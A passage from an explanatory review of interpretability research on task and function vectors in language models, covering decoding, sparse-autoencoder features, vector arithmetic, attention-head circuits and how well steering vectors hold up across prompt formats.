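Rebuilding the vector from the whole vocabulary does not settle what it contains either. A vector in GPT-J has only 4,096 numbers, so a rebuilt vector that matches 50,000 probabilities must point in nearly the same direction as the original. A good score then means that the optimiser has nearly recovered the original vector, whatever that vector contains. The lens also discards a vector's length when it normalises, so a rebuilt vector can have the right direction but the wrong length. This may partly explain why the full reconstruction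 did worse than the partial one on capitals, although both results varied a great deal between runs.

The test therefore rules out a narrow claim, that the most prominent decoded words account for the vector's effect. A separate argument from Todd and colleagues rules out another simple account, in which the vector is a fixed offset between words. Suppose that adding $a$ to the embedding of any word gave the embedding of its antonym. Then

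$$\text{big} + a = \text{small}, \qquad \text{small} + a = \text{big}$$

and substituting one equation into the other gives $2a = 0$. The offset would have to be zero, which would make every word its own antonym. The same contradiction arises for any task that eventually returns to its starting point, such as naming the next day of the week.

But a single antonym vector works in both directions, so the layers after the injection must do the conversion. This is hard to explain if the vector contains the whole mapping, and easier to explain under Hendel and colleagues' version of the encoding account, in which the vector supplies coefficients and the later layers apply them.

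### Steering where the lens recovers nothing

Nadaf made the largest comparison between a vector's effect and what can be read from it with the lens. The study covers twelve tasks and six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each task had eight prompt templates. To get a vector for each template, Nadaf averaged the last token's hidden state over 15 prompts with five demonstrations each, then subtracted the average for the same queries without demonstrations. Nadaf then tested each vector on the task's seven other templates, which gave 4,032 ordered pairs of templates across all tasks and models.

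Nadaf expected steering to fail wherever the lens could not recover the correct answer. Nadaf counted steering as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%, and the lens as successful if the correct token was among its ten highest-ranked tokens in more than 10% of cases at some layer. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 passed both tests and one failed both. In three, the lens succeeded and steering failed. In the remaining ten, steering succeeded and the lens failed. The gap was large for the capitals task in the base Llama model, where steering reached 88% accuracy with the best template and the lens never exceeded 5.6%.

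This is less paradoxical than it sounds, because these lens readings come from runs without the vector. At the last layer, the lens is the model's own output stage, so a low reading there means that the model was not about to give the answer. Without the vector, it gave the answer only 8% of the time. One would hope that a task vector succeeds where the unaided model fails.

The readings from steered runs are more informative. In the base Llama model, the lens still revealed the capital in at most 7.8% of cases after steering. This is puzzling, because if the model is about to write "Paris", "Paris" should score highly at the last layer. The most likely explanation is that the two measures are scored differently. Steering succeeds if the answer appears anywhere in the first five generated tokens, whereas the lens reading counts only if it shows the answer's first token at a single position.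 The largest gap between the steering and lens scores, 0.96 against 0.047, was for naming a word's first letter, and a single letter can easily appear by chance in the three tokens allowed for that task. Some of the gaps may therefore reflect the scoring more than hidden content.

Nadaf checked whether a better decoder would close the gaps. A tuned lens, which rescales and shifts each coordinate to make a middle layer resemble the last, closed only one of 14 gaps (the main comparison has ten). The small neural network closed five of the ten, but its results on object colours show why such probes need a control. It put the right colour in its top ten 82–88% of the time, while the same network trained on shuffled labels scored 88–99%. There are so few common colour words that a list of ten nearly always includes the right one.

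All these decoders were used to look for the answer to a particular query. Decoding the task vectors themselves shows more directly what they contain. Vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy on plurals, past tenses and Spanish translation decoded to fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "oman". Depending on the model, only 0.3–3.5% of the top fifty tokens were correct outputs for the task. Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode "computational instructions" rather than answers.

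That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since a vector that the lens cannot read need not be an instruction. It must also be reconciled with Todd and colleagues' plural vector, which did decode to plural nouns. The way Nadaf built the vectors may explain the difference. Every template names its task, as in "The plural of {X} is", so even the prompts without demonstrations specify what to do. Subtracting them could remove much of the task information and leave mainly what the examples add, such as the tendency to answer immediately with a single word. If so, these vectors would be poorly suited to finding the content of a task.

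### Similar vectors that do different things

Cosine similarity is a common shortcut for judging whether vectors from two prompts for one task both encode that task. It is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. In an earlier post by Nadaf on three tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, however, more similar vectors appeared to transfer worse. Across 2,688 transfers between templates in the base model, similarity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.572.

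Nadaf traced this to Simpson's paradox, in which pooling groups creates a trend that the individual groups do not have. The vectors for capitalising words and for reversing the sentiment of a sentence were very similar across templates, but they failed even on their own templates, with accuracies of 0.00 and 0.02. The antonym vectors worked fairly well, with an accuracy of 0.57, but were less similar across templates. Pooling the three tasks therefore linked high similarity with failure. Within the tasks, the correlations were only −0.15, −0.10 and +0.25.

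In the larger study, the pooled correlation shrank to between −0.20 and +0.13, depending on the model. The task a vector belonged to explained 40–58% of the variation in transfer accuracy, and Nadaf found that similarity explained at most another 1.1 percentage points. Vectors for spelling a word backwards were more similar across templates than those for any other task, yet they hardly worked on most models. A plausible reason is that a failed extraction leaves only what the prompts have in common, such as their formatting. Tight clusters of vectors are therefore weak evidence of shared task content unless the vectors also make the model perform the task.

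### Splitting the vector into parts

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and infer what each one stands for from the texts in which it is most active.

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, first tried running task vectors from Gemma-1 2B directly through an autoencoder. This produced more than ten features, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the reconstructed vector had less effect than the original. One reason is that a task vector is an average over many prompts, while the autoencoder was trained on individual hidden states.

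They then used the clutter as a starting point. They adjusted the weights $\theta$ on the features to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_1$$

The task loss measures how badly the model predicts the right answers when the rebuilt vector steers it, and the penalty pushes unnecessary weights to zero. Across several Gemma models, this removed 50–80% of the features while preserving the vector's effect.

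Many of the surviving features were easy to interpret. One for antonyms is active on the "and" in "hot and cold", just before the antonym appears. In prompts with demonstrations, about 90% of the activity of such features fell on the arrows, where the model has to produce an answer. When Kharlapenko and colleagues steered the model with single features, most helped with one task and had little effect on unrelated ones. A group of translation tasks shared a general translation feature and needed a second feature to specify the language.

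The translation result is some of the best evidence that task vectors have internal structure, because arbitrary codes for each language pair would not be expected to share a "translate" part. But the procedure selects features for their effect on accuracy, so, as with trained vectors, it may favour features that the original vector barely used. Also, a feature that is active on "hot and cold" in ordinary text belongs to something the model learned long before it was given the demonstrations, as the trigger account predicts.

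Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, chose the parts in advance. They worked with classification tasks, such as labelling film reviews positive or negative, and took their directions from the columns of the unembedding matrix that belong to the labels. The recognition direction is the sum of the label columns. The learning direction is the column for the correct label minus the average of the others. The names follow Pan and colleagues' distinction between task recognition and task learning. After projecting a task vector onto these directions, they could rescale its parts separately:

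$$u(\alpha, \beta) = \alpha\, v_{\text{recognition}} + \beta\, v_{\text{learning}} + v_{\text{rest}}$$

Setting $\alpha = \beta = 1$ gives the original vector. On two-label tasks, adding only the recognition part changed how likely the labels were relative to all other words, but hardly changed how likely they were relative to each other. Adding only the learning part changed the labels' likelihood relative to each other.

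Tuning $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also raised accuracy on new examples in all 16 combinations of two Llama models, four tasks and two ways of making the vector. On film reviews, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy rose from 80.4% to 82.8% with a vector made from demonstrations, and from 11.2% to 79.6% with one made from a written instruction. The second gain is partly an artefact, because Horiba and colleagues tested the original vector at the layer that worked best for the tuned one. Here that was the last layer, where extracted vectors usually fail. Tuning along random directions often helped too, though less reliably for vectors made from instructions. On a difficult task with Japanese financial texts, tuning helped Llama 3.1 8B little or not at all.

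The learning part should matter most to supporters of the encoding account, but its name overstates its role, because it is the same for every query. A constant push towards "positive" cannot distinguish a good review from a bad one, so the model still has to judge each review from its text. Accuracy was often high with a small $\beta$, and Horiba and colleagues suggest that the query's own hidden state may already separate the labels. So in these tasks, much of the vector's contribution seems to be getting the model to answer with one of the labels at all.

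### Adding and subtracting tasks

If a task vector has parts that correspond to parts of the task, it should be possible to recombine them. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". First-Copy returns Italy, First-Capital returns Rome, and Last-Copy returns France. They built a vector for the fourth task, Last-Capital, without using any demonstrations of it:

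$$v_{\text{Last-Capital}} = v_{\text{Last-Copy}} + v_{\text{First-Capital}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}}$$

If each vector is the sum of a part for position and a part for the operation, the "first" and "copy" parts cancel and leave "last" plus "capital". The correct answer to the example would then be Paris. The same method gives a composed vector for any other operation on the last item, and the table shows how well eight of these vectors performed in GPT-J.

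| Operation on the last item | Ten demonstrations | Extracted vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Capitalise | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Country to capital | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Present to past | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Singular to plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Capitalise first letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Product to company | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

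The composed vector for capitals scored 0.60, nearly twice the model's score with ten demonstrations and four times the score of a vector extracted from those demonstrations. Composed vectors also outperformed demonstrations on two other tasks. One possible reason is that GPT-J infers the combined task poorly from examples, so any vector extracted from those examples also represents it poorly. The vectors for the simpler tasks, which are combined to make the composed vector, may represent their tasks more accurately.

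On English to French, the model scored 0.45 with demonstrations but only 0.06 with the composed vector, so it had some ability to translate that the composed vector failed to elicit. The vector did little better on past tenses and plurals, relative to the scores of about 0.90 with demonstrations. If position and operation were always separate, additive parts of the vector, the method should not depend this much on the operation.

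Where the arithmetic works, it is hard to explain with the simplest form of the trigger account, because if each task had an arbitrary code number, adding and subtracting the numbers would give a meaningless result. But the parts of a composed vector can themselves be triggers. Todd and colleagues suggest that choosing a word from the context and transforming it may be complementary mechanisms, and that a composed vector triggers both. The model can already find the last item and name a capital, so the new vector only has to trigger the two together.

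Blending tasks is a different test from combining them into one, because the model has to hold several at once. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* describes prompts that mix several tasks, with twenty examples of each. After sums with answers in digits, English, French and Spanish, Llama-3 70B completed "91 + 83 →" by spreading its probability over all four correct answers, with 0.52 on one and between 0.11 and 0.22 on each of the others. This does not require training on mixed prompts. A small GPT-2 model that had only seen one task per prompt gave each of two tasks a probability of about 0.5 when its prompt mixed them equally.

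The vectors extracted from mixed prompts in Llama-3 8B lay between those for the separate tasks, at positions that roughly followed the proportions of the examples. This picture is a little flattering, since it uses two axes chosen to separate the tasks as well as possible. A more demanding test is to make the blend by hand:

$$v_\lambda = \lambda\, v_1 + (1 - \lambda)\, v_2$$

Injecting $v_\lambda$ made the model divide its probability between the two tasks, and for translation into German and Italian, the two correct words were usually the top two answers. But the model gave more probability to irrelevant words than it did with a mixed prompt, and the split followed $\lambda$ less closely. So averaging the vectors reproduces only part of the effect of a mixed prompt.

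Blending is also much more limited than writing a new rule. A mixture of "change to uppercase" and "change to lowercase" makes both outputs somewhat likely for every letter, but it does not select between them based on the input, as Dong and colleagues' mixed-case task requires.

### Following a rule and stating it

The encoding account would gain support if models that learn a rule from examples could also state it. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) tested this in *Beyond Prediction*, without extracting any vectors. They described items by seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and labelled them by a hidden rule. A rule might require one attribute to be high and another to be low. Four instruction-tuned models with 24 to 72 billion parameters were given 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to identify the rule uniquely.

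The models labelled new items correctly 67–83% of the time. When Liu and colleagues asked them to state the rule and then applied that rule to the same items, accuracy was 50–63%, where guessing would give 50%. No model named exactly the right set of attributes. They typically listed nearly all the attributes, about seven on average. The models did much better when the prompt supplied the true rule, so applying the rule was not their main problem.

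A model may use information that it cannot put into words, so the rule may still have been present in the hidden states. But the models' predictions were wrong for 17–33% of the items, which suggests that they had not worked out the exact rule either. They may have relied on a rough impression of which attributes go with which label, or on resemblance to particular examples. The examples contained enough information to do better. After training on both stating rules and predicting labels, a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, recovered 97% of rules of the hardest type and predicted 98% of labels correctly.

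Good performance from demonstrations therefore does not show that the model has compressed them into the rule that generated them, and we should not expect a vector extracted from such a run to contain more than the model inferred. Similarly, the word "translate" in a decoded vector could be part of a specification of the task or just the name of a familiar one.

On balance, the evidence favours a structured form of the trigger account. The translation features and the successful list arithmetic show that a vector can specify several things separately, such as the operation, the language or the position in a list. The encoding account is therefore right that a vector contains more than a bare pointer would. But every part that researchers have identified in a large language model corresponds to something the model could already do. The stronger encoding account requires recovering from a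 vector a mapping that the model first encountered in its demonstrations, and none of these experiments does this.

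## How the model writes and uses the vector

Decoding a vector only partly explains how it works, because the vector has no effect until later layers act on it. Researchers have therefore traced the whole route from the demonstrations, through the attention heads that write task information, to the heads that turn it into an answer. They mostly use ablation and patching. Ablation disables a component, for instance by replacing its output with its average value, and patching copies a component's output from one run of the model into another.

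### From the demonstrations to the last token

For every earlier token $j$, an attention head computes a key $k_j$, which later tokens can match against, and a value $v_j$, which holds the information it can pass on. At the last token, it computes a search vector $q$ and compares it with each key. (The usual name for $q$ is "query", but here that word means the unanswered item in the prompt.) The head's output $a$ is a weighted sum of the values:

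$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_i e^{q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}}}, \qquad a = W_O \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key, and the matrix $W_O$ converts the result into residual stream coordinates. The keys determine where the information comes from, and the values determine its content.

Todd and colleagues found that the attention heads with the largest causal effect in GPT-J attend mostly to the demonstrations' answers. In the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", these heads would attend mainly to "Red" and "Green". But "Red" alone could belong to many tasks, so its hidden state must already contain information about its relation to "Apple".

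In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced how Gemma-2 2B processes the demonstrations in a prompt, using five tasks. In the lower layers, the model builds a representation of each demonstration and adjusts it in light of the earlier ones. In the higher layers, it combines these representations to identify the task. The adjustment mattered more for some tasks than for others, and it may matter most when a demonstration is ambiguous. For example, "sheep → sheep" could be about plurals or about copying, but an earlier "dog → dogs" shows that the task is about plurals.

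Ambiguity also affects how much each demonstration contributes to a function vector. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) splits function vectors into weighted sums of contributions from single demonstrations. Unambiguous demonstrations get more weight because their keys are more similar to the last token's query vector and so attract more attention. Disrupting these keys made attention depend on position again, favouring recent tokens.

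### Two kinds of attention head

The older explanation of in-context learning attributes it to induction heads, which complete repeated sequences. After "A B … A", an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier A and raises the probability of B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, not only in literal copying.

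A model can't answer "Corn →" by literal copying, because Corn has not appeared earlier in the prompt. Function-vector heads are another possible explanation, since Todd and colleagues selected them for their effect on the correct answer. In GPT-J, some of these heads were also induction heads, while others attended to the demonstrations' answers but did not complete repeated sequences of random tokens.

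Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured induction on random sequences of 50 tokens, each repeated once, and scored function-vector heads using Todd and colleagues' method. The top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The scores were still related, since in most models the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

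This relationship makes simple ablations misleading. Yin and Steinhardt removed heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, using ten demonstrations. Removing either induction heads or function-vector heads lowered accuracy. But in models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

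Part of this gap comes from how the heads are scored. Function-vector heads are scored by how much they raise the probability of correct answers in few-shot prompts, while induction heads are scored on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt guarded against overfitting by testing on tasks they had not used for scoring, but the comparison still favours function-vector heads because they were selected for something close to the outcome. Induction heads mattered more on another measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Earlier work had used that measure, so its results conflict less with Yin and Steinhardt's than they seem to.

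Induction heads also develop earlier than function-vector heads. In seven Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, compared with about 16,000 for function-vector heads. Many heads that became function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which later fell. No heads changed from function-vector heads to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps the model develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, some heads may perform both functions, with their induction scores falling as they gain others. Yin and Steinhardt find this explanation less convincing because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts accuracy. Removing induction heads during training would be a more direct test. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared, so they may well support in-context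 learning early in training, even if they matter little by the end.

The balance between function-vector heads and induction heads also depends on how a model gets its layers. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablations in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, using three versions of a 3-billion-parameter design: a standard model, one grown during training by duplicating blocks of layers, and one that ran the same block twice. Function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot performance in all three, but the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the standard one did. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two early ones.

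*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) finds that function-vector heads barely overlap with the heads whose activity is most consistent when the prompt format changes. A large causal effect therefore does not imply that a head's activity is stable across formats.

### Encoding the task and decoding it

Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, divide in-context learning into encoding and decoding. They start from a Bayesian formula for the answer $y$ to a query $x$, given demonstrations $S$ and a hidden task $z$:

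$$p(y \mid x, S) = \int p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid S)\, dz$$

Encoding infers the task from the demonstrations, $p(z \mid S)$, and decoding applies it to the query, $p(y \mid x, z)$.

To see how the two develop, Han and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on regression problems with sixteen inputs, of which only four affected the output. There were four possible groups of relevant inputs. A model that recognises the group needs about four examples to solve a problem, while one that doesn't may need up to sixteen.

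Early in training, the hidden states for all four groups overlapped, and the model treated every problem as having sixteen inputs. Then the states for one group separated from the rest, and the error on that group fell abruptly. Once all four had separated, the model solved every problem with the more efficient four-input method. At that point, replacing the hidden states at layer 5 with the average for another group raised the error sharply. Earlier, while three of the groups still shared a cluster, swaps among those three had little effect on the error.

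These clusters look more like triggers than full encodings of the task. They identify which inputs matter, but the average state for a group can't contain the regression weights of a particular problem, because those change with every prompt. The model presumably still gets the weights from the demonstrations. Han and colleagues also trained a model on several families of regression that one algorithm can solve. It performed well on most of them, but its hidden states did not separate by family. A model's hidden states may therefore separate tasks only when the tasks require different computations.

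For pretrained models, they measured "task decodability" by finding the ten nearest neighbours of the hidden state just before the answer, among states from known tasks, and checking whether a majority vote gave the right task. The tasks included finding the first noun in a sentence and applying a logical operation such as AND to two binary numbers. Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and the non-transformer model Mamba were generally more accurate on tasks with higher decodability, and decodability and accuracy rose together during the training of OLMo-7B.

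Han and colleagues then tried to improve decodability in Llama-3.1-8B by fine-tuning its early or late layers, or by using a prompt that gave a stronger signal about the task.

| Change to Llama-3.1-8B | Word-type tasks: decodability | Word-type tasks: accuracy | Binary tasks: decodability | Binary tasks: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| Fine-tune first ten layers | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
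| Fine-tune last ten layers | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Stronger prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

They take the advantage of fine-tuning early layers as support for their account, since those layers encode the task. But the stronger prompt made the word-type tasks slightly more decodable than early fine-tuning did, while producing only half the accuracy. Fine-tuning the early layers must therefore have improved something besides task recognition. Fine-tuning the late layers also raised accuracy on the binary tasks by 40 points without changing decodability, so accuracy is limited by how well the model carries out the task as well as how well it recognises it.

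### When a single vector forms

A model can learn in context without forming a usable task vector. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* tests this on the small regression transformers described earlier. In a three-layer model, an extracted vector gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions. The vector formed only when the prompt started with a placeholder token and had nothing between each input and its output. When an arrow-like token separated them, as in Hendel and colleagues' prompts, the paper found no sign of a task vector.

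The successful vector seems to contain real task content. The six weights that the model had to infer came from six overlapping clusters, so a vector could in principle just identify the cluster. Each weight varies around its cluster's centre with variance 1/4, and each centre has length 1. Knowing only the cluster would leave

$$\frac{6 \times 1/4}{6 \times 1/4 + 1} = 60\%$$

of the error made by always guessing zero. The extracted vector left only about 20% of the random-prediction error, so it must carry information about the particular weights.

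In deeper models, the task information spread over several layers. An eight-layer model learned well from demonstrations, but its extracted vectors did little better than chance. The researchers could prevent this by adding a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\ell\big(M(S, x),\, y\big)}_{\text{with demonstrations}} + \underbrace{\ell\big(M(x'; \tau),\, y'\big)}_{\text{with the vector only}}$$

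Here $\ell$ measures the error of the model $M$, and $\tau$ is a hidden state that the model forms at a chosen layer while reading the demonstrations $S$. The new term trains the model to answer another query $x'$ from $\tau$ alone. With $\tau$ in a middle or late layer, the vector worked nearly as well as the demonstrations, and the model often handled unfamiliar prompts better. A failed extraction may therefore mean that the model spreads the task over many places, which ordinary training does not particularly discourage.

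### Injecting a rule and removing its readers

A very simple task gives the clearest view of what happens after injection. A prompt might contain "cup^tree^cup" and "lamp^road^lamp", followed by "shoe^milk^". The rule is ABA, so the answer is "shoe". Under ABB, it would be "milk". The words are arbitrary, so a model can't rely on their meanings.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) identified three stages in Llama3-70B. Abstraction heads in the early layers represent each word by its role, such as "same as the first". Symbolic induction heads in the middle layers continue the pattern of roles. Retrieval heads in the later layers find the word that fills the predicted role.

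*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) found the same stages in Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. In Gemma, they were already detectable with one example, when accuracy on ABA was only 17%. As the number of examples increased from one to ten, the effect of individual heads grew up to eightfold, and the most important heads stayed largely the same.

Wessel then built a function vector for each rule from the average outputs of 29 heads, multiplied it by 25, and added it at the last token of a prompt with no examples. In some runs, Wessel also disabled the heads of one stage.

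| Gemma 2-2B, no examples in the prompt | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector | 86% | 89% |
| Function vector, symbolic induction heads disabled | 65% | 89% |
| Function vector, retrieval heads disabled | 13% | 29% |

Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.5%, so the disturbance alone does not explain the gain. The function vector can largely replace the output of the symbolic induction heads, but not retrieval. This makes sense because averaging over prompts with different words removes any particular word from the vector. The vector can specify "repeat the first word", but another component still has to find "shoe".

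However, the experiment used only two rules, and Gemma could already carry out both, so the vector needed to convey little more than a choice between them. The multiplier was also large, so the experiment shows what the later heads can respond to, but not how strong the signal normally is.

Patching avoids the multiplier. Wessel copied the outputs of seven symbolic induction heads and nine retrieval heads from a ten-example run into a prompt with no examples. Accuracy on ABA rose from 1% to 56%. Given the same prompt, the model output the prompt's first or second word depending on which rule the ten examples had followed.

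### Heads that work against the answer

Some heads that respond to the task don't help the model perform it. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied three Pythia models that had to infer a rule from four labelled pairs of numbers. For example, a pair might be labelled A if its sum was above 7 and B otherwise. Wang selected heads sensitive to the demonstrations' labels and separated those that supported the correct answer ("writers") from those that opposed it ("cancellers").

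Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task. In Pythia-410M, on one task, removing the writers lowered the log-probability of the correct label relative to the wrong one by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both barely changed it, so an experimenter who only removed both kinds together could wrongly conclude that these heads do not matter.

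These models could barely do the tasks, though, with 55–61% accuracy when choosing between two possible answers. Replacing the writers' outputs with averages instead of zeros raised accuracy on the second task in all three models. The evidence is stronger for opposing effects on log-probability than for any division into helpful and harmful heads.

The heads' roles also changed with the task. Removing one group of cancellers from Pythia-410M made correct antonyms less likely, so those heads must support antonyms. Wang selected heads differently from Todd and colleagues, so the two sets may differ. But function vectors for every task usually come from one fixed set of heads. If some of those heads oppose particular tasks, that could be one reason the vectors work so unevenly.

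### Looking up the answer in the demonstrations

For a mapping that the model can't have learned in training, the demonstrations may do more than supply a task vector. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied prompts that label sentences with arbitrary words, such as "foo" for pleasant ones and "bar" for complaints. In three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, they found a process much like looking up an entry in a table:

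1. At each label, about twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of the preceding sentence. The hidden state at "foo" now contains both the label and the fact that it followed a pleasant sentence.
2. At the final arrow, the model represents the class of the new sentence.
3. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers match that class against those stored at the labels and copy the labels that fit.
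4. Later layers turn the result into an answer, while about two dozen "brake" heads push against the most recent label.

The counts are for Qwen3-4B. Gao and Gao used patching in this model to separate the two parts of each entry. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt reverses the correct answer, and copying only the values at the labels in layers 21–29 reproduced 86% of that effect. When they instead changed the class of one demonstration's sentence, the keys carried most of the effect. The readers therefore use the sentence's class to find an entry and the label to answer.

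Gao and Gao describe how much attention a reader gives to matching labels as

$$m = \frac{n e^{L}}{n e^{L} + (N - n) + r + e^{L_0}}$$

where $n$ of the $N$ labels match, $L$ is a matching label's score relative to a non-matching one, $r$ covers the other tokens, and $L_0$ is the score of the first token in the prompt. The first token serves as a default target. When $L_0$ is high, the readers attend there and copy little from the labels. If some label has appeared more than once, a signal at the final arrow lowers $L_0$ relative to $L$ and so lets the lookup proceed. With constants fitted on twelve demonstrations, the formula predicted attention well for prompts with one example per class, but it failed for prompts with eighteen demonstrations.

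In Qwen, disabling twenty readers lowered the log-probability of the correct label relative to the other label by 0.74, about as much as the model's entire preference for the correct label on such prompts. Disabling twenty random heads had almost no effect. Removing the brakes, which oppose the correct answer on average, roughly tripled the preference but biased the model towards the most recent label. These heads may therefore correct a bias, and so may some of Wang's cancellers.

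In this circuit, the mapping stays at the label tokens and the upper layers read it from there for each query, so the model still needs the demonstrations. This does not fit Hendel and colleagues' formula, $f(x; A(S))$, in which the model compresses the demonstrations into a vector and then no longer needs them. Gao and Gao liken the code for the new sentence's class to a function vector, but the resemblance is loose because that code changes with the query and contains neither "foo" nor "bar". Some other vector might still induce the task, but the model does not need to create one to use this circuit.

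### What the later layers contribute

A task vector has an effect only if later components can act on it. This fits both the trigger and encoding accounts, since the coefficients in a linear classifier also have no effect until they are multiplied by the input. What supports the trigger account is how much of the task those later components already contain. In Wessel's experiment, the vector supplied a rule, but the ability to follow it was in the weights before the model received any examples.

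Models that lack the later machinery provide similar evidence. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models made-up word endings for "big", "small", "one" and "many". The prompts showed three of the four combinations of size and number and asked for the missing one. When the researchers patched in the hidden state for a different requested value, every model switched to the corresponding form if the prompt had already shown it. The Pythia models rarely switched if they had to construct the form themselves. They represented the request well enough to select an existing form, but usually could not use that representation to construct a new one.

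One can still defend the encoding account by arguing that a vector supplies variable content to a general procedure. The regression vectors are the best example, because they carry information about particular weights and the later layers can apply many different weights. Wessel's results also show that the content can be fairly abstract. In Llama 3.1-8B, patching the symbolic induction heads raised accuracy on ABA to 83% whether or not the two prompts shared any words. Patches from prompts with different words kept only about two-thirds of the effect in Gemma and about half in Qwen, so the signals in those models are partly tied to particular words.

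Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* that when a family of tasks varies along a few underlying dimensions, the recoverable task information should lie in a correspondingly small subspace of the model's activity. A vector in that subspace could specify how much of each dimension a task needs, rather than only pick a task from a list. They limit the claim to structured families of tasks and do not claim to have recovered the full circuit.

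This evidence suggests that a task vector is more like the arguments passed to a function than the function's code. The vector can carry detailed information, but the model must already have a function that can use it.

### The same mechanism, but not the same vector

Several of these studies found similar mechanisms in different models. This is a form of universality, but it does not mean that a vector from one model will work in another.

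| Study | What recurs | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and Steinhardt | Both kinds of head in twelve models | Function-vector heads matter more in larger models |
| Kapl and colleagues | Function-vector heads matter more for few-shot performance | Grown and looped models rely more on induction heads |
| Wessel | Three-stage circuit in three model families | How far the rule signal depends on particular words |
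| Gao and Gao | Lookup at the label tokens in three models | Which heads do each job, and how strictly repeated labels control the lookup |

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) finds that transformers trained from scratch only on an abstract rule task also develop abstraction heads, although a different mechanism, a rotation, then applies the rule to the query. Gao and Gao trained small transformers to look up labels, and the models developed the signal for repeated labels only when lookup was unreliable for labels that had appeared once. Similar training pressures can evidently produce similar mechanisms, which helps explain why these mechanisms recur.

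None of these studies tests whether a vector from one model works in another. Separately trained models can share a mechanism and still differ in size and coordinates. Gao and Gao fitted the repeated-label signal separately for each size of Qwen3, even though two models with the same number of layers had their five strongest readers in the same positions.

The closest thing to an exchange between models was a comparison of the base version of Qwen3-4B with its instruction-tuned version. The heads identified in the base model still carried the lookup after tuning, and the base model's direction for repeated labels gave the expected reading on all 144 test prompts. But the tuned model began as a copy of the base model, so it inherited the coordinates as well as the mechanism.

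A shared mechanism might make it easier to transfer task vectors between unrelated models, because the receiving model would already have attention heads that respond to the right kind of signal. But a fitted alignment map could also make the transfer succeed without a shared mechanism.

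## Testing whether the vector survives a change of prompt format

Before testing a task vector in another model, researchers can test it with a different prompt in the same model. Prompts for the same task can differ in small ways, such as the labels and punctuation around each example, or in larger ways, such as whether the model has to write a word or choose one from a list. Task vectors mostly still work after small changes, but they work much less well after larger ones.

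### New layouts and ordinary sentences

Todd and colleagues extracted GPT-J's function vectors from prompts in a single layout, with "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each output. They then tested the vectors on prompts in 20 other layouts, such as "x: … f(x): …" and "text: … label: …". Adding the vectors raised average accuracy on their six main tasks from 6.2% to 40.0% in zero-shot prompts, and from 32.3% to 76.2% in prompts with ten examples whose labels had been shuffled.

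They describe this as similar to the results in the original layout, which seems generous. If the model would score 100% with demonstrations in the new layouts too, the recovery fraction on zero-shot prompts was

$$R = \frac{40.0 - 6.2}{100 - 6.2} \approx 36\%$$

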